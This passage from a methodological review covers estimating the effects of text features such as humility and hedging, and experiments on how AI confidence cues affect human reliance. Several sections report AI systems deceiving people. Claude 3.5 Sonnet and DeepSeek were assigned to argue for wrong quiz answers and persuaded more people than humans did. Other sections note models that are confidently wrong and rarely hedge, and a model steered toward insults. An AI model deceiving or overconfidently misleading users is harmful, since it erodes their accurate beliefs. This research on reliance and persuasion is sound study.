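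Erasing everything in the representation that predicts tone is not a good solution, because the differences that need correcting also predict tone. For example, sales figures are four times as common in the humble Mill Street arguments as in the confident ones, so erasing all information about humility would also erase information about the figures.

Neubrander and colleagues instead mask the words that define the feature before computing the representation. For hedging, a researcher would delete words such as "might" and "undoubtedly" from every text and leave the figures in place. Masking preserves overlap if the remaining words reveal no more about the tone than the other content does. In simulations, it gave less biased estimates than using the full text.

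Replacing the words with blanks is riskier than deleting them, since blanks that appear only in humble texts can reveal the tone. Masking also works better for hedges than for humility as a whole, because a researcher can list hedges but not every way to reply respectfully to an objection.

### Word counts against a small neural model

Tierney and colleagues tested such corrections on the human-edited arguments from their experiment, where comparing each argument with its own edits gives a trustworthy answer. They created 100 semi-synthetic datasets by combining real texts with altered ratings. Each text's chance of inclusion depended on how respectful raters had found it. The researchers then raised the ratings of respectful texts and lowered those of disrespectful ones, so that respectfulness would distort a raw comparison. They also added an effect of humility for the methods to detect.

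The researchers tried two neural estimators. TextCause uses a representation of each text to predict its rating with and without humility. The Treatment Ignorant (TI) estimator also makes these predictions, then uses them to estimate propensity scores. For comparison, they used word counts in place of a neural representation.

Weighting based on word counts almost always gave the right answer. TextCause consistently found no effect, and the TI estimates were close to the uncorrected difference. Predicting the ratings directly from word counts, without weighting, also gave wrong answers.

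The table shows the share of texts with extreme propensity scores, at or below 0.1 or at or above 0.9, in a single run for each rating:

| Rating | TI estimator | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 33% | 17% |
| Enjoyable to talk to the author | 29% | 17% |
| Informative | 24% | 17% |
| Well articulated | 21% | 17% |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | 17% | 17% |
| Persuasive to the evaluator | 15% | 17% |

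Tierney and colleagues highlight the gap for aggressiveness, but there was no such gap for persuasiveness, and the TI estimates were wrong there too. A larger share of extreme scores therefore can't be the whole explanation. A few very extreme scores may have caused some of the error. Every dataset contained at least one score of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the weights impossible to calculate, so the researchers had to cap the scores or drop texts. They also suggest that the neural representation may have failed to capture respectfulness at all.

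The researchers' benchmark is weak evidence for their conclusion that bigger language models are not always better. Both neural estimators used DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, and they did not compare it with a larger one. They also did not test the two newer methods described below, one of which uses a much larger model.

Respectfulness was also an awkward thing to hold fixed, because respect is part of their own definition of humility. Comparing only equally respectful texts removes part of the effect the method is supposed to measure.

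### Balancing the other content in advance

Researchers can avoid representations altogether by choosing or building texts whose other content is already balanced. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, define the feature effect as an average over the other content:

Feature effect = Σ_b (E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]) × Pr(B = b)

Here b is one combination of other features, such as "short, with sales figures", and Pr(B = b) is the share of texts with that combination. A raw comparison gives this effect if the other features are equally common in humble and confident texts, or if they do not affect readers.

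Researchers using existing texts can match humble and confident texts on every feature likely to matter, but any feature they overlook can still bias the result. Fong and Grimmer examined 29 text-based survey experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66% of them, another difference between the texts could have caused the effect, and 97% used only one text per condition.

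In their own experiment, Fong and Grimmer measured how information about past US commitments to Hong Kong affected support for protesters there. They wrote roughly 15 variants of each of seven features, such as the protesters' bravery or China's treatment of its citizens. They joined two or three variants at random to make each text, which produced 555,660 different texts. They then estimated the effect of each feature with an ordinary regression. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) describes the design and reanalyses the data.

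Information about US commitments raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points out of 100 in December 2019 (95% interval 1.8 to 8.6) and by 2.7 points in October 2020 (0.3 to 5.1). Each round had about 2,000 participants, and a tone effect of one or two points would be hard to detect even in a study of this size.

Using many texts also lets researchers measure a feature they had overlooked and adjust for it after the experiment. However, this design works better for hedges that can stand alone, such as "I'm no planner", which could be one of the interchangeable parts of a Mill Street argument. A word like "might" sits inside a sentence, so it could not be a separate part.

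### Adjusting for a model's internal representation

When nobody knows what to balance, Imai and Nakamura propose using the numbers inside the language model that produced the text. Their method has five steps:

1. Have an open model, one whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, write the texts or repeat existing texts word for word. Show each reader a text at random and record the response.
2. Label each text as having the feature or not, by hand or with a rule such as a list of keywords.
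3. Extract the model's internal representation of each text. For Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, the researchers used 4,096 numbers from the last layer.
4. Train a neural network to condense these numbers into a summary, the "deconfounder", that predicts readers' responses. The network makes separate predictions for texts with and without the feature.
5. Estimate propensity scores from the deconfounder and combine them with the predictions.

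The benchmark's implementation of TextCause trained its representation to predict both the feature and the responses, which encourages the representation to encode the feature. Imai and Nakamura train the deconfounder to predict only the responses. Their network makes separate predictions for texts with and without the feature, so the deconfounder doesn't have to encode it. However, the training doesn't prevent the deconfounder from encoding the feature, so researchers still have to check the propensity scores for extreme values.

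Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the predicted responses to a text with and without the feature, and let π be its propensity score. The estimated effect is the average over all observations of:

μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π)

The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the predicted effect, and the remaining terms correct for errors in the predictions. Suppose a humbly worded argument has a predicted response of 52, or 55 if it were worded confidently, and a reader's actual response is 50. If π is 0.5, this observation contributes 52 − 55 + (50 − 52)/0.5 = −7. If π is 0.01, it contributes −203. A few texts with poor overlap can therefore dominate the average.

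The method needs an open model, but a closed commercial model could write the Mill Street arguments and the open model could then repeat them. In the researchers' simulations, repeated texts gave more precise estimates than newly written ones.

The more serious restriction is separability, the assumption that someone could change the feature without changing any other content that affects readers. "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession. But changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" also requires changing "her" to "his", so nobody can vary the title while holding the pronoun fixed. Many hedges have the same problem. If "might" makes a claim both humbler and weaker, and readers respond to the strength of the claim, the method can't separate the effect of humility from the effect of a weaker claim.

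Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 biographies of invented politicians, with simulated responses. In the separable case, the feature was military background, and the content to adjust for was the biography's topic and sentiment. In the other case, they defined both using two topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator". The table shows the average error in the estimated effect over 200 simulations. The true effect was between 10 and 20 points.

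| Distortion from other content | Imai and Nakamura | No correction | TI estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, weak | −0.33 | 3.61 | 0.58 |
| Separable, moderate | −1.07 | 7.95 | 2.09 |
| Separable, strong | −14.6 | 86.0 | 208 |
| Not separable, weak | 3.23 | 2.20 | 6.18 |
| Not separable, moderate | 6.70 | 4.39 | 12.1 |
| Not separable, strong | 76.3 | 44.0 | 207 |

The method removed most of the error when the feature was separable, although under strong distortion the remaining error was as large as the effect itself. When the feature was not separable, the method did worse than no correction, and its 95% intervals missed the true effect in almost every simulation. A researcher who uses it on hedges that also weaken claims could get a narrow interval that excludes the true effect.

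The method gave plausible results with human readers. In 5,291 ratings of real politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100, it estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points. For the same effect, TextCause estimated −4.3 points and the TI estimator gave an implausible 45.7.

For the Hong Kong texts, the method's estimates were 6.2 and 2.0 points, close to the 5.2 and 2.7 from the original analysis. The two older estimators gave about 25 points for the first round. The close match is encouraging, but Fong and Grimmer had already balanced the other content by design, so a method that corrected almost nothing would probably have come close too. None of these tests concerned tone.

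The method's key assumption now seems at least partly testable, although Tierney and colleagues considered it untestable. In the simulations, propensity scores near zero were a warning that separability had failed. Imai and Nakamura also suggest editing only the feature in the texts, collecting new responses, and checking that the estimate stays the same. This check is effectively a minimal-pair experiment, though, and a researcher who can run one has less need for the correction.

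An extension of the method accounts for disagreement among readers about whether a text is humble. It divides the effect of the wording on responses by its effect on the share of readers who perceive humility. If humble wording lowers support by 3 points and raises that share by 60 percentage points, the effect among readers who notice the difference is −3/0.6 = −5 points. This assumes that wording has no effect on readers who don't notice it, which is doubtful for a word as small as "might".

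### Steering one feature while the model writes

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, control the feature while the model is writing. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that translates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and people can interpret many of them, such as one for insults. The method works as follows:

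1. Use labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments, to find features that distinguish the two groups.
2. Strengthen one feature while the model writes. If a is the model's internal activity, ‖a‖ its size, w the feature's direction and α the chosen strength, the new activity is a′ = a + α‖a‖w.
3. Measure how strongly the feature appears in each finished text, and compare the top fifth of texts (T = 1) with the bottom fifth (T = 0).
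4. Convert each text into an embedding with a separate model. From each number Xⱼ in the embedding, subtract the value that T predicts: X̃ⱼ = Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ(T).
5. Adjust for the cleaned embedding X̃ when estimating the effect on readers.

Steering alone is not enough because it can change a text's position along with its tone, so a comparison of the steered texts would mix the effects of both. In an example from the paper, the researchers had an open model write a city council member's reply to a resident who had asked for a ban on leaf blowers. When they left the model's insults feature unchanged, the reply supported the ban. When they moderately strengthened the feature, the reply opposed a ban because it would hurt businesses and homeowners. When they strengthened it further, the reply mocked the resident's "failed attempts at relevance".

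Feldman and colleagues prove that the error after adjustment is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other content still differs between the two groups and L is the most that readers' responses can change per unit of that difference. If L is 2 points and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 2 points. Their proof gives a tighter limit of Lδ, which would be 1 point in this example. Nobody can observe δ directly with real readers, so the formula doesn't provide a usable margin of error.

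The researchers generated 607,500 texts with three open models and simulated responses with a true effect of 5. For features that responded well to steering, adjusting for the full embeddings gave an average error of about 4. Cleaning the embeddings first reduced this to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the model. A simpler cleaning method, which removes only the direction in which the embeddings vary most, gave errors of 1.0 to 1.2.

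For features that responded poorly to steering, cleaning each number separately could fail badly, with an average error of 379 for one model. The simpler version's average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.1.

These simulations favoured the method because the researchers calculated the simulated responses from the cleaned embeddings. Cleaning gives both groups of texts roughly the same average on every number in the embedding, so the responses contained little of the distortion that a correction is supposed to remove. The results are good evidence that adjusting for full embeddings does harm, but much weaker evidence that cleaned embeddings correct for real differences between texts.

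Subtracting each group's average could hide a real imbalance between the groups, as the 200 Mill Street arguments show. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for texts with sales figures and 0 for texts without them, and it averages 0.8 for humble texts and 0.2 for confident ones. After the subtraction, both groups average zero, so a simple linear adjustment has no imbalance to correct. It estimates an effect of +0.2, the same as the raw comparison, when the true effect is −2.5. Feldman and colleagues use more flexible models that might recover some of the lost information, but Neubrander and colleagues describe the same danger in erasing everything that predicts the feature.

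A fairer test would apply both newer methods to the benchmark datasets from Tierney and colleagues, where people wrote the arguments and the edits provide an answer to check the estimates against. Imai and Nakamura's method would first need an open model to repeat each argument. The test would cover only the cleaning and adjustment in Feldman and colleagues' method, because nobody steered the writers.

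## Hedges on an AI's right and wrong answers

Readers are better off if an AI's wrong answer fails to persuade them. The experiment with three levels of confidence could not show this, because every factual answer in it was correct.

Researchers who study this problem usually measure reliance, which means acting on what the AI says. It differs from persuasion, which is a change in belief. A patient in a hurry, for example, may follow a chatbot's advice on a dose without being convinced by it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

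An average rate of agreement can hide how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined one assessment based on photos with another based on specifications. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had made the AI 75% accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. This cue was not a hedge, but a hedge could have the opposite effect and make people reject both right and wrong advice more often.

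### Medical answers with hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of hedges on both right and wrong AI answers. American workers on Mechanical Turk answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could click on the AI's sources or search the internet.

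One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers hedged a randomly chosen half of the answers, using first-person hedges for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and general hedges for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. The final sample was 404 people, after the researchers excluded 38% of responses under preregistered rules.

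| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges (104 people) | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges (92) | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| General hedges (94) | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI (114) | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. General hedges also reduced agreement and increased accuracy, but not significantly. The exploratory analysis in the last two columns suggests that the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Even so, the group without AI did much better on those questions than either hedged group.

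First-person hedges lowered one measure of trust, participants' desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. General hedges did not lower it, and neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy participants believed the system to be.

Kim and colleagues based their hedges on Oba and Berger's work, in which personal wording made recommendations more persuasive, but here it seems to have made the answers less persuasive. A likely reason is that "I'm not sure" expresses doubt, whereas "I'd argue" commits the speaker to a claim. *I'm Not Sure, But…* also describes the hedge as replacing the "Yes" or "No" that opened each answer, so the edit did more than add uncertainty. Readers of a hedged answer had to work out the verdict from the rest of the text, which may have lowered agreement a little by itself.

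Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, the hedges were unrelated to whether the AI was wrong, but they could still improve accuracy by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

The hedges may also have made people more careful about answers that had none. Within the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, a non-significant difference. Both figures are about ten points higher than the accuracy of the group that never saw a hedge. This comparison between groups is rough, because the figures come from different statistical models and the groups may have differed by chance. If hedges do make people more careful about unhedged answers, an experiment that compares the two kinds of answer within the same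 person will miss much of the effect.

These results don't justify hedging every answer. In the general group, a hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right (from 94.8% to 83.1%) and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%). If those effects held for other systems, the gains and losses would cancel for an AI that was right about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower readers' accuracy by about nine points.

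Stronger hedges could reduce reliance much more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The paper's percentages are nearly all multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

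### Readers who only see the answer

Checking seems to be important, because the effect of low confidence was not limited to wrong answers in a much larger experiment where people judged an answer on a screenshot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, usually a label or a percentage, though one version used wording such as "not all the sources I checked agree".

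On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Low confidence made readers slightly more doubtful of both right and wrong answers, and the size of this effect did not differ detectably between the two. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by only about 0.15 points, so most participants could barely tell which kind they were reading.

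The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell further among those who had seen high confidence, and participants reacted most harshly to confident errors. An experiment that ends before readers learn whether the answer was right would miss this effect of sounding sure.

### Hedges placed only on wrong moves

Placing hedges at random shows what a hedge does by itself, but a useful hedge would appear mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the ideal case, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the AI's board and has to judge from its message whether it chose the right piece.

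The raters were 210 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through the research platform Prolific, with 41 to 43 in each of five conditions. They read recorded conversations rather than playing the game themselves. They rated how likely each move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, and said whether they would accept the move or intervene.

With the AI's original messages, raters accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. The researchers then added hedges to the messages with descriptions, using the unhedged versions as the baseline. The hedged messages were only about a word longer on average, so length is unlikely to explain the results.

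In one condition, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. In another, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty. The researchers asked the model, in a separate request, for the probability that each piece was the intended one, and calculated the entropy of its reply:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of piece i, and H is higher when the probability is spread over more pieces. The message received a hedge if H was above 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces (ln 4 ≈ 1.39).

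The table compares acceptance of the same moves with and without the hedging policy:

| Type of move | Hedges placed using the truth | Hedges placed using the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, hedged | No such moves | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

When only wrong moves were hedged, acceptance of those moves fell by 25 points. Acceptance of right moves fell by five points, which was not significant. These raters told right moves from wrong ones about as well as raters who could see the AI's board.

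Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves also fell, from 51% to 37%, and raters thought the AI sounded less confident even when it did not hedge. This resembles the apparent spillover in the medical experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues do not report a test for spillover.

The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to where hedges belonged. Using it put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. That means 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study, so random placement would have done nearly as well. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell by 38 points, though this result is descriptive and based on few moves.

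Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a hedge based on such a weak signal can do more harm than good. Their evidence is stronger for a lack of benefit than for harm. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong moves was 10 points with these hedges and 21.5 points with descriptions alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Accurately placed hedges produced a gap of 37 points, significantly larger than both, although the difference from descriptions alone was no longer significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests.

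The raters' choices had no consequences, so the experiment measures how much they intended to rely on the AI's answers. A real player who rejected a right move might ask a question and lose only a few seconds, while a patient who rejected correct medical advice could lose much more.

### Calibration and the placement of hedges

Expressed confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the speaker is right. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

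Calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. Suppose an AI says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and gets 35 right, and says it is 60% sure of another 50 and gets 30 right. The error is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. If the hedges are words, the researcher first has to assign a number to each phrase.

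An AI's stated confidence helps readers choose between answers only if right answers tend to get more confidence than wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. An AI that is right 60% of the time and always says "I'm 60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but readers learn nothing about which answers to reject. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

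In the puzzle recordings, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities gave its moves an average confidence of 0.97, but only 53% of the moves were right. A mathematical adjustment reduced the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. It did not make the confidence scores better at separating right moves from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after).

An invented example shows why it matters which answers are hedged. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. Readers accept 80% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones, whether the AI is right or wrong. When they reject an answer, they choose the opposite one. The feature effect of a hedge is therefore always −30 percentage points.

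| Where the 40 hedges go | Right: unhedged / hedged | Wrong: unhedged / hedged | AI answers accepted | Readers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges used | 60 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 80 | 56 |
| Only on wrong answers | 60 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 68 | 68 |
| At random | 36 / 24 | 24 / 16 | 68 | 53.6 |
| Only on right answers | 20 / 40 | 40 / 0 | 68 | 44 |

The three ways of placing hedges all reduce the number of answers readers accept from 80 to 68. But readers' accuracy rises by 12 points in one case and falls by 12 in another. A persuasion experiment that recorded only acceptance would show the same result for all three.

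The general rule is:

Change in correct answers = (hedged wrong answers × fall in acceptance) − (hedged right answers × fall in acceptance)

Hedging can reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers by different amounts. In the puzzle experiment, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on more wrong moves than right ones, but acceptance fell further on the right ones. If one rater judged each of the 42 hedged moves, the hedges would prevent about 4.6 acceptances of wrong moves and cause about 4.9 rejections of right moves, so the total number of errors would barely change.

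### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

Models' hedges carry some information about accuracy, but not reliably. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values people give to 115 phrases, such as 0.50 for "tossup" and 0.99 for "definite". They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases in their answers. The phrases, interpreted using the human values, predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

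Prediction improved when Duan and colleagues used the model's own record of right and wrong answers to fit a new number to each phrase. Ordinary readers don't have that record, so they must rely on what the phrase means when people use it. Both models are now old, and the researchers asked them to hedge, which most users don't do.

Models may hardly hedge unless asked to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed their puzzle turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, fewer than 1% of the replies were general hedges. GPT-5 did ask for clarification on 16.7% of turns when it saw the pieces as images, and it asked more often when the recorded move had been wrong. The newer GPT-5.5 asked on only 6.2%.

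The models were also confidently wrong when shown extra pieces that looked like the target. Their accuracy fell sharply, but their stated uncertainty barely rose. They tended to settle on one lookalike instead of spreading their probability across them all. Hedges based on this uncertainty would be missing from these wrong answers, where readers most need them.

Whether a model hedges at all may be more informative than which hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan ranked hedges by the internal confidence behind them and checked whether the ranking stayed the same across tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 when they included "no hedge" as an option and 0.39 when they left it out. Most other models' rankings also became less consistent without it. These rankings are based on internal confidence, so they don't show that the unhedged answers were more accurate.

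### Recording the truth in a persuasion experiment

A persuasion experiment on factual topics should include both right and wrong answers. Researchers should establish the correct answer to each question before anyone reads the texts, and they should not rely on the model for it, since a deceptive persuader may sound surest about its false claims. They should report separately how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. They should also report readers' own accuracy, either before and after reading or in a group without AI.

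Researchers also need to record how they placed the hedges. Placing them at random within right answers and within wrong answers isolates the effect of hedging on each. To predict how a deployed model would affect readers' accuracy, researchers need to know how often that model is right and which answers it hedges without being told to. Readers in the experiment should have the same ability to check answers as people in the setting of interest, because a hedge that prompts people to use a search engine may be of little use to people without one.

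Opinion topics have no answer key, so a researcher who finds that a hedge reduced support for closing Mill Street can't call the change an improvement or a loss. The argument's factual claims can still be right or wrong. If one claim is that shops on a similar street gained customers, researchers can check the figures and ask readers whether they believe them. But two readers can accept the same figures and still disagree about the closure because one cares more about the shops and the other about access for delivery drivers.

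## Persuasive conversations in which the model's confidence was not randomised

Most of the experiments so far gave each reader a single finished text. People more often encounter language models in conversation, where several large studies have found models more persuasive than humans. One of these studies attributes part of the advantage to confident wording. But the researchers observed how confident the persuaders sounded and did not randomise it, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself.

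### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 888 people in the United States took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 exchanged messages with another participant who acted as persuader, and 354 exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model from Anthropic) in the same role. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

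Some questions were trivia, some asked for forecasts, and others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as "The Ballet of the Swan" as the title of Edvard Munch's famous painting. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic payment.

| Persuader | Agreed with a truthful persuader | Agreed with a deceptive persuader | Accuracy, truthful persuader | Accuracy, deceptive persuader |
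|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. (Agreement and accuracy don't match exactly because the researchers scored agreement on forecasts against recent trends and accuracy against what later happened.)

Overall, quiz takers agreed with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers, perhaps because most people already knew the right answers, so a truthful persuader had fewer people to convince.

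In a follow-up with 559 new participants, the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3. They had no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the types of question that both had used. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when it was deceptive (34.7% against 28.2%).

Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its success fell by about one point with each further question. The fall was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, and human persuaders showed no such decline. Whatever gave Claude its lead seems to have worked less well after people saw it defend answers they knew were wrong.

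Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14. Per word, humans hedged roughly 40% more often than the models. The models used more "maximizers", which are confidence markers such as "absolutely" and "completely". The researchers suggest that this confident wording helps to explain the models' success, in line with the confidence heuristic.

### How the mediation analysis works

To test this idea, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Let X be 1 for a quiz taker paired with Claude and 0 for one paired with a person. Let M be the number of maximizers per 100 words in the persuader's messages, and let Y be the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker ended up agreeing. The analysis fits two regressions:

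M = i₁ + aX + error

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + error

Here a is the number of extra maximizers Claude used. The second regression compares quiz takers who had the same kind of persuader, and b is how much agreement rises with each extra maximizer. The advantage that Claude keeps after this adjustment is c′, the direct effect. The results combine as follows:

Indirect effect = a × b

Total effect = c′ + a × b

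Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more agreement. The indirect effect through maximizers was therefore about 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), out of a total advantage of roughly 8 points in these models.

Claude used 0.60 fewer hedges per 100 words, but quiz takers agreed no less with persuaders who hedged more. The same calculation for hedges therefore doesn't support the idea that Claude won by hedging less.

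The researchers also put five features into one model: maximizers, hedges, total words, emotional tone and "boosters" such as "very". The table shows the main results in percentage points of agreement:

| Part of the effect | Claude against humans | DeepSeek against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Through maximizers | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Through boosters | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.0 |
| Through all five features | +6.2 (p = 0.057) | +3.2 |
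| Direct effect | +1.7 (not significant) | −4.6 |

For Claude, only the path through maximizers was significant, and the researchers conclude that length alone is not enough to explain its advantage. But the path through total words had a much larger estimate, 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 620 more words than a human persuader over the whole quiz, and the standard error implies a gap of nearly four standard deviations. Very few humans can have written as much as Claude typically did, so the regression can't separate the effect of writing more from the effect of being Claude. Because of this same overlap problem, length remains a possible explanation for Claude's advantage.

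DeepSeek's results look stranger. Its style seems to have helped it by 3.2 points, while its direct effect was negative, leaving no overall advantage. The researchers suggest that confident wording helped DeepSeek and that some unmeasured feature of its messages worked against it. (The figures are also hard to reconcile. The two parts add up to −1.3, the reported total effect is −0.75, and the raw averages put DeepSeek 3.2 points ahead.)

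### Why the indirect effect may not be an effect of confidence

Because of random assignment, Claude's total effect and its effect on the number of maximizers (a) can be interpreted as causal. The effect of maximizers on agreement (b) cannot be interpreted this way from random assignment alone, because the researchers did not randomise how many maximizers persuaders used. The indirect effect is therefore causal only if nothing else influences both how many maximizers a persuader uses and how readily the quiz taker agrees.

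An invented example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose that maximizers have no effect at all and that an AI is exactly as persuasive as a person. Half the quiz takers are friendly and half are sceptical. Friendly ones agree more, and their friendliness also draws more enthusiastic language out of the persuader:

| Persuader | Friendly quiz takers | Sceptical quiz takers |
|---|---|---|
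| Human | 2 maximizers, 70% agree | 0 maximizers, 50% agree |
| AI | 3 maximizers, 70% agree | 1 maximizer, 50% agree |

The AI uses one more maximizer on average, so a = 1. Among quiz takers with the same kind of persuader, two more maximizers go with 20 points more agreement, so b = 10. The estimated indirect effect is therefore a × b = +10 points, and since the total effect is zero, the estimated direct effect must be −10. Both estimates are false. DeepSeek's opposing effects could have arisen in the same way, even if no hidden feature made it less persuasive.

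A quiz taker's friendliness could easily have affected the model's wording, because the researchers' prompt told the model to adapt its style to its partner's tone. In one of the sample chats, a quiz taker who had just agreed with Claude wrote "Absolutely" and "EXTREMELY". A model that copied this style would use more maximizers because its partner agreed with it. The prompt also forbade disclaimers, which partly explains the models' lack of hedging.

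The difference in wording was also tiny. Claude wrote around 700 words over the quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words is about one extra maximizer across ten questions. It's hard to believe one word moved agreement by 1.5 points. The researchers say that maximizers may stand in for something they did not measure.

The word lists are another reason for doubt. The maximizer list has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used five times in two of the sample chats. The hedge list includes "about" and "doubt", so "I know nothing about art" and "no doubt" each count as a hedge.

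For DeepSeek, even the first regression lacks random assignment, because DeepSeek's quiz takers and the human persuaders' quiz takers were in different experiments. A better test would be to tell half the Claude persuaders to hedge, which would cost little more to run.

### Assistants that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomised the assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was right on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

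The table shows how often the assistant won on that last question:

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question the participant was surely right about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
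| 3: question the participant was surely right about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of participants out of a correct answer they had been very sure of. With feedback, participants did learn, mostly by losing their initially high trust.

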